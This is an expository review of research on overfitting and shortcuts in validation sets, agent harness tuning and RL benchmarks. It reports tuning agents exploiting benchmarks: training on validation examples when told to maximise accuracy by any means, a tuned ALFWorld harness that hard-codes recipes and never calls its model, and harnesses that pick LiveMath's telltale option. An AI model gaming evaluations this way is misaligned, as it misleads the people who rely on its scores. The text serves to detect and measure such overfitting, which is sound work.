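Machine-learning researchers have reused the same validation and test sets for years, often with less harm than these results might suggest. For instance, the models that did best on the original ImageNet test also did best on Recht and colleagues' new version. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful strategies usually have short descriptions, which can contain little detail about the validation set.

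The argument starts from a list of $M$ possible strategies that does not depend on the validation set. For any one strategy, its score on $n$ validation items is unlikely to be far from its true score. With $M$ strategies, the chance that at least one score is far off is at most $M$ times as large. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every strategy on the list satisfies

$$|\text{validation score} - \text{true score}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

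The margin grows very slowly with the length of the list because $M$ appears inside a logarithm. With 5,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.9 points for a single strategy and 4.2 points for one chosen from a million. With 16 items, the margins are 34 and 74 points, so the guarantee is almost useless.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether real strategies are short by having Claude Opus agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. An "explorer" agent repeatedly changed its training program and checked the resulting model's validation score. Another agent then summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens, enough to name a type of network and a few settings. A fresh agent had to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data, without the explorer's code or any validation data.

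The researchers repeated this at 41 points where an explorer had found a new best model. In 38 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. Agents given an empty summary produced models that were only about as good as the explorers' first ones, so the 32-token summaries did contain useful information.

The formula gives only weak support here because the number of possible 32-token texts is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the margin would be about 20 points. The formula also covers the fresh agent's model and not the explorer's. The experiment's result is stronger evidence, since a fresh agent would have been unlikely to match the explorer if the explorer's success had depended on quirks of the validation set.

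### One bit of feedback at a time

A second experiment limited what the explorer could learn about the validation set. After each submission, the explorer received only one bit of information, which told it whether the new model had beaten the best one so far.

This rule gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. Suppose the explorer can submit 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the $j$-th improvement, the only thing the explorer has learned from the validation set is which submissions were improvements, and the number of possible histories is

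$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$$

There is one possible history at the first improvement and about 14 million at the seventh. Bertran and colleagues replace $M$ with $N_j$ in the formula and divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation items, the margin only about doubles, from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

On held-out data from all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those that saw full scores. On the five classification datasets, their validation scores differed from their held-out scores by at most 1.9 points.

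Agent benchmarks are usually much smaller than these validation sets. With the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, the same rule would give margins of 18 points at the first improvement and 35 at the seventh. One-bit feedback would still limit what a tuning model could learn about the tasks, but it could not guarantee a small gap.

### When agents exploit the validation set

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit. They told the explorers to maximise validation accuracy by any means and let them read the validation examples, which they could not do before. They also shrank the validation set on five of the datasets, in one case from 5,000 images to 200.

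The agents soon began to train their models on the validation examples. At 38 of the 102 points where an explorer found a new best model, the model was seriously overfitted, with a validation score more than 10% better than its held-out score. To test for overfitting, the researchers gave fresh agents summaries of up to 128 tokens and asked them to reproduce the results. The fresh agents failed to do so in all 38 cases of serious overfitting, and in only 6 of the other 64.

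This tests for crude cheating. The fresh agents had no validation examples, so they could not have trained on them even if the summary had described that strategy perfectly. The test might miss subtler forms of overfitting. The researchers also changed the instructions, the access and often the size of the validation set together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Tuning compared with trying again

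A tuning loop runs the agent many times, and an agent that makes several attempts at a task is more likely to succeed at least once. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared tuning with simply repeating the task, allowing each method up to five attempts per task. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Without the benchmark's tests | With the benchmark's tests |
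|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Best of five attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt, tuned harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Without the tests, the model chose the best of its five attempts. With the tests, a successful attempt was identified whenever there was one, which gave repeated attempts an advantage over a single attempt with the tuned harness. When any success among the tuning loop's five attempts also counted, the loop reached 79.0%, still slightly below simple repetition.

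An agent can repeat a task with the tests only if the task comes with tests, but a tuned harness might help with any later task. To check this, the researchers tuned the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose by 1.2 points, GPT-5.4's stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 1.4 points.

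When Wang, Zhu and colleagues tuned and tested the harness on the same tasks, tuning raised single-attempt success by only 2.1 points. They conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, but their figures fit a simpler explanation, which is that tuning barely helped even on the tasks it had used, so there was little gain to lose on new ones. Choosing the best harness on 10 tasks is also very imprecise, since each task accounts for 10 points of the score.

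Tuning a harness can raise an agent's success rate without enabling it to solve many new tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tuned a harness for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on three sets of classification problems. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges in a legal case, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose by 25 points, but the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by only 3. The researchers then applied the harness to three other datasets. Single-attempt success rose slightly on two of them, but on all three the model solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than with the original harness.

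Other changes to a harness help on many tasks outside the search set. In the same study, a question-answering agent had to identify the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the right page. The tuned harness instead searched for a name from the first search's results, and answered correctly 122 times. Following up a new name is a good way to answer many questions, so the improvement does not depend on having seen this particular question.

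Tuning was also clearly better than repetition in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own harness as it played each public game, and its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of moves. The researchers wanted the agent to do well in the game it was playing, so they did not test the harnesses on other games. The result shows that tuning can help an agent adapt to a task, but it does not measure the generalisation gap.

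### When tuning produces a large gap

AgentSWE's Creation tasks and the one-bit experiment lie near opposite ends of the range.

| | AgentSWE, Creation tasks | One-bit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Items used for tuning | 2 | 5,000 or more |
| What the tuning agent sees | The cases, scores and written feedback | Whether each model is a new best |
| Held-out material | Includes untested parts of the requirement | New items from the same population |
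| Gap | 39 points in the follow-up experiment | At most 1.9 points on classification |

The evidence is strongest for the number of search items, because Hu and Tang varied it and kept the rest of their loops unchanged. Access to the tasks probably matters too. A builder that can read two cases can write code for just those two, whereas an agent that sees only a score has to find changes that work across thousands of items.

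The room for real improvement also matters. Ursekar and colleagues started from deliberately simple harnesses, and the best tuning models produced large gains on unseen test tasks. On questions about a collection of office documents, Claude Opus 5 raised the agent's score from 34% to about 76%, closing 63% of the gap to a perfect score. On Terminal-Bench it closed up to 29% of the gap, whereas Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found no average gain. One likely reason is that Ursekar and colleagues' starting agent solved only 24% of the tasks, compared with 63% in the other study. Even so, most harnesses submitted in *HarnessOpt-Bench* scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score seen during tuning. Ursekar and colleagues could not tell how much of this drop came from selection bias rather than differences between the two sets of tasks.

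A small set of fresh tasks is enough to remove the average bias from a tuning loop's reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts from each loop on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took about a tenth of the resources used for tuning. For loops with 16 search items, it cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error can still hide a real improvement, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

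## When held-out tasks share the same shortcut

Scoring a tuned agent on held-out tasks removes the inflation that comes from luck or memorised details, but it cannot expose a trick that works throughout a benchmark. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, many questions offer the option "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven", which is right every time it appears in the search and test questions. An agent that always picks this option can do well on new LiveMath questions without doing any mathematics, and its generalisation gap may be close to zero.

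A *shortcut* is a rule that, because of an accident of the benchmark, lets an agent score well without doing the work the task calls for. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A *task-specific* shortcut relies on recognising particular tasks, for example by opening a certain document whenever a certain question comes up. A *benchmark-wide* shortcut relies on a regularity throughout the benchmark, such as LiveMath's telltale option.

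Suppose three agents each score 50% before tuning and 70% on the search set afterwards.

| What the tuning added | Search tasks | Held-out tasks | Gap | Held-out tasks without the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to particular tasks | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 50% |
| A benchmark-wide shortcut | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50% |
| A better method | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 70% |

The gap between seen and held-out scores reveals memorised answers, but a shortcut that works on both sets of tasks produces the same gap as a better method. When harness tuning brought no gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, Wang, Zhu and colleagues attributed this to task-specific shortcuts. A shortcut that worked across the whole benchmark would have raised the held-out score too, and nothing in the results would have looked wrong.

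### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked inside tuned harnesses for the source of their gains. They start with the original harness $H_0$ and the tuned harness $\hat H$, and build two more for comparison. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original harness with as much computation as the tuned one uses. If the tuned harness calls the model ten times per task, for example, the original might run ten times and take the majority answer. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the tuned harness with every detected shortcut disabled and everything else left alone. With $S$ for the score on the search set, the three parts of the gain are

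$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})$$
$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$
$$G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

The total gain is the sum of overfitting ($O$), the effect of extra computation ($T$) and the remainder ($G$). Suppose tuning raises a score from 40% to 80%, the original harness reaches 50% with extra computation, and the tuned harness falls to 60% without its shortcuts. Overfitting then accounts for 20 of the 40 points, extra computation for 10 and the remainder for 10.

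Extra computation is not a shortcut, and its benefit may well carry over to new tasks. But a user could have achieved the same improvement by adding computation without tuning anything, so the improvement doesn't show that the harness is better.

Ding and colleagues studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning program. Of the three tuning programs, Meta-Harness rewrites the harness's code, SkillOpt edits a document of written advice, and AHE changes several components at once. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the edits for all three. Four combinations showed no statistically significant gain. In the other 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%. Together they explained more than half of the gain in 14 of these combinations.

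These averages conceal large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 cases. In the other eight, overfitting explains only 3% of the gain on average. The overall figure of 54% therefore reflects the choice of benchmarks more than it reflects harness tuning in general.

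Each question in CREATE calls for many varied answers, and long lists of good answers score higher, so calling the model more often is an obvious way to raise the score. One tuned harness made 20 calls per question. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the original harness scored higher than the tuned one when both used the same amount of computation.

The SWE-bench Verified gains came mostly from changes that would help with other code. One harness warned the model when a command had failed to change any file. It also warned the model when a fix added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. This second rule was fitted to the benchmark, because successful fixes in the search set were usually short, and it could make an agent reject a correct solution to a larger problem. Disabling it removed 23% of the gain.

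### An ALFWorld agent that never calls its model

With its original harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved none of the 50 ALFWorld games in the search set. With the harness that Meta-Harness produced, the agent solved all 50. The new harness had 503 lines of code, up from 66, and never called the language model. It matched each instruction against fixed patterns, looked up the object's likely location in a table of 47 objects, and followed recipes such as taking anything that needs heating to the microwave. Meta-Harness did much the same for a model with 2 billion parameters.

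A program of this kind solved 93.3% of the held-out games, although Ding and colleagues had made those games unusually different from the search set. Of the 120 held-out games, 75 belonged to three types of chore that the search games left out, such as cooling an object or moving two objects. Another 20 took place in bedrooms, which were also missing from the search set. Kapoor and colleagues had suggested keeping whole types of chore out of training for ALFWorld, but doing so here did not reveal the problem.

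Ding and colleagues think Claude Opus 4.8, the tuning model that wrote the program, had already learned about the benchmark. The program included a recipe for cooling things in the fridge, although none of the search games required one. The held-out chores were therefore probably familiar to the model, even though they were new to the tuning process. The score also doesn't measure Qwen3.5-0.8B's ability, since the program would have scored equally well with any other model attached, or with none.

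Not every tuned ALFWorld harness transferred. All five models whose harnesses Meta-Harness tuned reached 100% on the search games, but the largest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did worse on the held-out games than it had with its original harness.

### The telltale option in LiveMath

In LiveMath the shortcut comes from the benchmark itself. The telltale option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions. All three tuning programs found it. Meta-Harness wrote code that searched for the option's wording and returned that option before calling the model. SkillOpt wrote advice to treat it as the default answer, and AHE added an instruction about it to the prompt.

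With the harness from Meta-Harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall test score was 60%, which on its own would look like a good mathematics result for a very small model.

The size of a fall between search and test can depend on how common the shortcut is. With the same accuracies of 100% on questions with the telltale option and 31% on those without it, the agent would score 72% on a set with the search questions' mix. The score could therefore fall by 12 points simply because fewer test questions contain the telltale option, even if the agent's accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same.

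### Held-out scores and validation

Outside ALFWorld, the usual comparison of search and held-out gains did reveal a gap. The held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 settings and less than half as large in 8. In 4 settings, the tuned harness did worse on held-out tasks than the original harness.

Ding and colleagues also tried a standard safeguard while tuning with Meta-Harness, scoring each candidate harness on a separate validation set and showing the tuning model only the average score. They then compared the harness that had the best search score with the one that had the best validation score.

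Choosing by validation score raised the average held-out result by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered it on CREATE. It helped in 10 of the 16 settings and hurt in 6. The small gain on LiveMath is expected, because the telltale option also appears in the validation questions, so using the shortcut raises the validation score too.

In 14 of the 16 settings, the harness chosen by validation still gained less on held-out tasks than the best search gain. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems, because selection bias alone would usually produce such a difference. The validation sets were also small, with 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

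### What counts as overfitting

Ding and colleagues describe their overfitting figure as a lower bound. They can remove only the shortcuts they find and can disable without breaking something unrelated. Any other shortcuts stay in the neutralised harness and add to the remainder, which is therefore an upper bound on the real improvement.

The remainder can also include luck. Two SWE-bench Verified harnesses had no detected shortcuts and used no extra computation, so all of their gains fell into the remainder. Yet both did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks, and their search gains were equivalent to only four and six of the 48 tasks. Selection bias is a plausible explanation, but the method has no separate category for it, and a harness that won by luck contains nothing for an auditor to disable. The significance test does not correct for selection bias because it treats the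 winner as the only candidate.

The bound also depends on what people regard as a shortcut. A language-model agent proposes how to match the computation and which parts of the harness to disable, and a human reviewer checks both. Some of these decisions are debatable. People use microwaves to heat food in real kitchens as well as in ALFWorld, so a procedure that heats a potato in one is not clearly specific to the benchmark. One ALFWorld harness told the model not to repeat an action after the reply "Nothing happens", and Ding and colleagues grouped this with the simulator rules they counted as overfitting. On SWE-bench Verified, however, they treated the very similar warning about commands that change no file as a general improvement.

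The figure is a lower bound on the shortcuts under one definition of overfitting. A reviewer with a narrower definition would have reported a smaller figure, and a developer who only wanted a cheap program for ALFWorld might not consider the 503 lines a shortcut.

### Changing the protocol and keeping the tasks

Auditing code requires someone to recognise the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues instead look for its effect, using a method called CHASE. They change a benchmark's *protocol*, the way it presents its tasks, including file names, formats, tool output and the order of results. The questions, answers, available evidence and scoring stay the same. An agent's improvement should survive these changes if it came from a better method, but if it came from a habit such as always opening the first file, it should disappear when the files are shuffled.

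Let $R$ be the score under the original protocol and $R_b$ the score under a changed one. The *lost gain* of a tuned harness $H$ is

$$\Delta_b(H) = [R(H)-R(H_0)] - [R_b(H)-R_b(H_0)]$$

As before, subtracting the scores of the original harness $H_0$ corrects for differences in difficulty. Suppose a change lowers the original harness's score from 50% to 45% and the tuned harness's score from 70% to 50%. The tuned harness's score falls by 20 points, but its gain over the original falls from 20 points to 5, so the lost gain is 15 points.

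CHASE uses this measure during tuning. One model, the Proposer, edits the harness. Another, the Challenger, then looks for a protocol change that would eliminate the improvement. Programs check that the change leaves the tasks intact, and tests on fresh tasks confirm that it reduces the gain. CHASE archives confirmed changes and from then on accepts a harness only if no archived change reduces its gain by more than 5 points.

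Zhu and colleagues accept that a harness may adapt to its benchmark. Writing the final answer as "Answer: X" so that the scoring program can read it is ordinary adaptation. But a harness that favours option C because the correct answer is often in that position is using a shortcut, which shuffling the options would expose.

Their example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, is less clear-cut. The Proposer told the model to keep an explicit unit for every number, which is sensible advice for figures in thousands or millions of dollars. The new harness scored 8.2 points above the original on the search questions. When the Challenger changed the format of the search results, the new harness scored 5.1 points below the original. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model had been looking for units in their usual place, just before a table.

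### Known shortcuts in Syn-Ledger

The clearest test uses Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks into which Zhu and colleagues built removable shortcuts. They compared CHASE with several other tuning methods, including HarnessEvolve, which checks its changes on held-out tasks but never alters the protocol. The table gives results on 208 tasks not used for tuning.

| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts | Lost gain |
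|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% | |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 points |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | −17.8 points |

An ordinary held-out test would have ranked HarnessEvolve first by more than 6 points. Once the shortcuts were removed, it scored 20 points lower than CHASE. The original harness's score also fell by 67 points, so the model must have been using the shortcuts before any tuning.

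CHASE's gain was larger without the shortcuts, so its lost gain is negative. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since scores could rise by at most 18 points with the shortcuts and 85 without them. The comparison between the two tuned harnesses avoids this problem because it uses their scores on the same tasks under the same protocol.

### Twenty-one coding tasks

The test on real software is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues took 51 of the hardest tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revised version of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and used 30 for tuning and 21 for the final comparison. The archived protocol change put tags around the bug report and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. Each harness had five attempts at each of the 21 tasks under each protocol, or 105 attempts per protocol.

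| Harness | Solved, original protocol | Solved, changed protocol | Gain, original | Gain, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 60 | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | 8.57 points | 3.81 points |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | 11.43 points | 10.48 points |

HarnessEvolve lost more than half of its gain, and CHASE lost less than a tenth. But HarnessEvolve succeeded in only four fewer attempts, and the original harness succeeded in one more, which accounts for CHASE's entire loss. The 105 attempts also cover only 21 tasks, and the 95% intervals for the differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero.

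An earlier stage of the same experiment suggests how noisy the results are. The protocol change increased an intermediate harness's gain by 16 points on one group of ten tasks and reduced it by 16 points on another group of ten. The change was added to the archive because of the second result.

CHASE also had an advantage in the final comparison. Neither method had seen the 21 tasks, but CHASE had tuned its harness to withstand the protocol change, which was new to HarnessEvolve. The result shows that an agent can learn to cope with a known change of format. A protocol change that neither method had used would test whether CHASE's harness is robust more generally.

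Two other experiments come closer to that. In one, Zhu and colleagues withheld the shortcut-free version of Syn-Ledger from CHASE during tuning. In the other, they tested the harnesses tuned on OfficeQA on 90 questions about a different collection of documents. CHASE scored 30.4%, the original harness 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%, and the interval for the difference between CHASE and HarnessEvolve excludes zero.

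It can also be hard to decide which protocol changes are fair. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the archived change gave every search result an extra field stating a boundary offset of −10 lines, but left the text and its line numbers unchanged. Every harness, including CHASE's, scored lower with the extra field. An agent that relies on its tools' output could reasonably be misled by such a field, which is different from exploiting a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues accept that a lost gain proves only sensitivity to the change. Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on what the agent can rely on in actual use.

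Their mathematical guarantee does not rescue the small sample. Even in its most favourable case, where an archived change removes every shortcut, it adds a margin to the measured loss of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4a/\alpha)}{n}}$$

where $a$ is the number of protocols in the archive, $n$ is the number of tasks and the confidence level is $1-\alpha/2$. With two protocols, 21 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin is about 129 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 tasks.

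### Training on the test set

A different check on held-out tasks is to find out how much an agent would gain from having seen them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a language model on a benchmark's training split and another, which they call the oracle, on the test split itself. They then scored both on the test split. The *Oracle Performance Gap* is

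$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P(M_{\text{test}}) - P(M_{\text{train}})}{P(M_{\text{test}})}$$

where $P$ is accuracy on the test split and the subscript gives the split used for training. Unlike the ordinary generalisation gap, it compares two models on one set of questions, so differences in difficulty cannot affect it.

Qwen2.5-3B scored 87.04% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems after reinforcement learning on the training split and 87.98% after reinforcement learning on the test questions. The 0.94-point difference gives an Oracle Performance Gap of 1.07%. Chen and colleagues repeated this with a 7B model, with supervised fine-tuning, and on three other benchmarks. MATH and DeepScaler contain competition mathematics, and HeadQA contains Spanish medical exam questions. The table gives the gaps as percentages.

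| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning, 3B | Reinforcement learning, 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, 3B | Supervised fine-tuning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.00 | −0.05 | 22.45 | 34.58 |
| GSM8K | 1.07 | 0.16 | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| DeepScaler | −0.77 | 0.66 | 16.50 | 36.04 |
| HeadQA | 0.49 | 0.53 | 25.00 | 32.01 |

Seeing the test questions in advance made almost no difference with reinforcement learning. The gap also stayed below 2% when the training algorithm was DAPO, when the model was Meta's Llama-3-8B, and when the questions came from three other sets, covering general knowledge, medicine and logic.

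The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is less clear than the table suggests, because the fine-tuning often made the models worse. The untrained 3B model scored 62.20% on MATH, but only 40.00% after fine-tuning on the test questions themselves. Both model sizes also scored lower on GSM8K after this kind of fine-tuning. On HeadQA, the fine-tuned oracles' reported scores match the untrained models' to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. When an oracle scores below the untrained model, its score can't be treated as an upper limit on what a model could gain from training on the test questions.

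Dividing by the oracle's whole score also makes the gap look small when training added little. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning on the test split raised the 3B model's score by 4.96 points, and training on the other split raised it by 4.02. The second model therefore missed 19% of the available gain, although its Oracle Performance Gap is only about 1%. HeadQA provides better evidence, because the 7B oracle gained 23.4 points there and the ordinary model gained 23.0, so the ordinary model missed less than 2% of the gain.

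### Redundant questions or general habits

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test splits are redundant, so a model can learn everything the test contains from the training questions. If that were the whole explanation, training on the test questions should give a model no advantage over training on the training questions, whatever the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the same splits produced large gaps, which count against this explanation, but they are weak evidence because those models were damaged.

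The alternative is that this kind of reinforcement learning teaches little about particular questions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that it supplies little information. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every word of a worked solution. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes $k$ answers and learns only which were correct, which gives it at most $k$ bits per question.

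Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76% to 91% by adjusting only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Adjusting many more parameters raised it to about 95%, while supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%. Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits, far too few to store the answers to 7,500 problems, so most of the improvement must come from something that applies across problems. Some of it may come from presenting answers correctly, because under a different training and testing set-up the model scored 88.2% before any adjustment, and adjusting 13 parameters raised that only to 91.8%.

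This does not fully explain the results of Chen and colleagues, whose training could adjust billions of parameters. They also collected five answers per question in each of five passes. That gives up to 25 bits per question, and recording which of four options is correct takes only two. Their oracle had enough information to memorise many HeadQA answers, but it seems not to have done so.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of the problem, and the official answer was slightly wrong. This training could still raise the model's score on a 500-problem MATH test from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems. Scores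 rose in every branch of mathematics in the test. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of such gains, but not all, to better formatting of answers.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the improvement from reinforcement learning to particular words. Qwen3-4B solved 10.0% of 120 hard competition problems before this training and 19.3% after it. The researchers let the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

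Starting with a word that works for every problem is a general habit. The later substitutions contributed more, and none of the fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried, such as inserting "Wait", had the same effect, so these substitutions may involve mathematical judgement about the specific problem. They still cannot be memorised answers if the problems were absent from the training data, and the researchers had removed the duplicates they found.

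These results favour the alternative, but the claim of redundancy is still partly true. If training on one problem improves a model as much as training on all 1,209, the other 1,208 are redundant for that kind of training, though they may not be for a model that learns from worked solutions.

The gap could also close if the model had already seen both splits before training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen models the beginnings of benchmark problems and found strong signs that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had seen the problems in pretraining. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because training raised the model's scores, but training can also raise scores on problems that a model partly remembers. Their similar results for Llama-3-8B make it less likely that contamination of Qwen models alone is responsible.

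A shortcut that runs through the whole benchmark would have the same effect. Reinforcement learning on either split of LiveMath could teach a model to choose the telltale option, and the Oracle Performance Gap would then be close to zero. A small gap therefore shows that seeing the test questions gave no advantage under one kind of training, but it does not show that the model learned mathematics.

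### Three stress tests

Chen and colleagues added three tests to find weaknesses that the test split had missed.

The distance test trained 7B and 3B models on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested them on five sets of increasingly different ones. After training, the 7B model scored 7.25 points higher on the nearest set and 2.5 points lower on the farthest. The 3B model scored 2.25 points higher and 3.75 points lower on the same sets. Each set had only 80 problems, so the losses on the farthest set could be due to chance, but the steady decline in both models is harder to attribute to chance. The decline also limits how much the alternative explanation can account for, since purely general habits should help about as much with distant problems as with near ones.

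For the difficulty test, a language model sorted MATH problems into five levels, and Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each. The five 7B models averaged between 78.6% and 80.1%, but their scores on the hardest level ranged from 52% to 64%. The model trained on that level scored highest on it, which looks like the missing advantage of seen tasks.

Comparing scores on training problems and new problems gives contradictory evidence about memorisation. Training on the hardest level raised the 7B model's score by 12 points on the training problems but only 2.5 points on new problems of that level, as memorisation would produce. The 3B model, however, gained 3 points on the training problems and 25 on new ones. Scores on new problems move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests there are only about 40 problems per level. Chen and colleagues also used those same problems to choose which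 stage of training to report.

The third test replaced a familiar rule with a false one. One problem defined speed as time divided by distance and asked for the speed of a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours. The model gave the usual answer, 60, but the stated rule gives 1/60. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones for the 7B model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3B model. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning. But they did not report how the untrained models did on the altered problems, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning strengthened the habit, weakened it or left it unchanged.

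None of these tests shows whether the gap is small because the questions are redundant or because training teaches little about particular questions. A benchmark of invented facts could show this if each fact appeared in only one split. Nothing in the training split would then help with the test split, so redundancy could not close the gap. If the oracle had a large advantage on this benchmark, that would show that reinforcement learning can store task-specific information, and redundancy would be the better explanation for the results on ordinary benchmarks. If the oracle still had almost no advantage, the cause would be the training.

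## Separating memorised from transferable behaviour

Researchers can test what a system has learned by altering a task and checking whether the system's behaviour changes to match. This is more direct than shuffling a benchmark's files or training a model on its test questions, which both leave the tasks unchanged.

A system's behaviour is *memorised* if it depends on features specific to the task instances the system has seen, and *transferable* if it still follows what the task requires when those features change. For example, the table shows the answers of three solvers that all get this problem right: "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils are left?"

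| Change to the problem | Correct answer | Recalls the answer | Uses a fixed formula | Follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Mia becomes Omar | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 boxes of 8, gives away 2 pencils | 22 | 19 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 boxes of 6, gives away 2 boxes | 12 | 19 | 22 | 12 |

The fixed formula multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third. It transfers to any new numbers but fails when Mia gives away boxes. Behaviour is therefore memorised only relative to some change, and anyone who calls a model's behaviour memorised should name that change. The distinction is also a matter of degree, because a model might follow the text on most altered problems and use the formula on the rest.

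### Methods, facts and habits

A pupil who learned column addition by rote has memorised it in the everyday sense, but the method transfers to numbers the pupil has never added before. It does not transfer to base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8, if the pupil still carries at ten. For example, 35 + 47 is 83 in base 9, but a pupil who carries at ten gets 82.

Some tasks require a memorised fact, such as the meaning of `\Z` in the Django username bug. Knowing that fact helps with any program that has the same bug, whereas remembering which line the official fix changed helps only with that task. An agent relying on the general fact would still be giving a memorised response if the prompt described an invented version of Python in which `\Z` meant something else and the agent used the usual meaning anyway.

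Interface habits, such as AgentLM-14b's reliance on WebShop's original commands, are harder to classify as memorised or transferable. Those commands worked for every product in the shop, so the habit transferred to new shopping requests but not to a new interface. This would not matter to a company that used only that shop, but it matters for any claim that the agent can shop online in general.

### New numbers and new rules

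Changing names and numbers is the mildest alteration. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates, so that a program could fill in new names and numbers while the solution steps stayed the same. The scores of language models of the time varied between versions, and fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of the tasks instead. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven kinds of task, each in an ordinary version and at least one altered version that required the same procedure. The models had to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as base 10. They also had to work out what programs do in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and judge whether a chess opening was legal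 when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions.

The models did consistently worse under the altered rules, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks they still did better than chance. Familiar alterations lowered scores less than unfamiliar ones. The models were better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 placed chords best in drop D, which is popular with guitarists.

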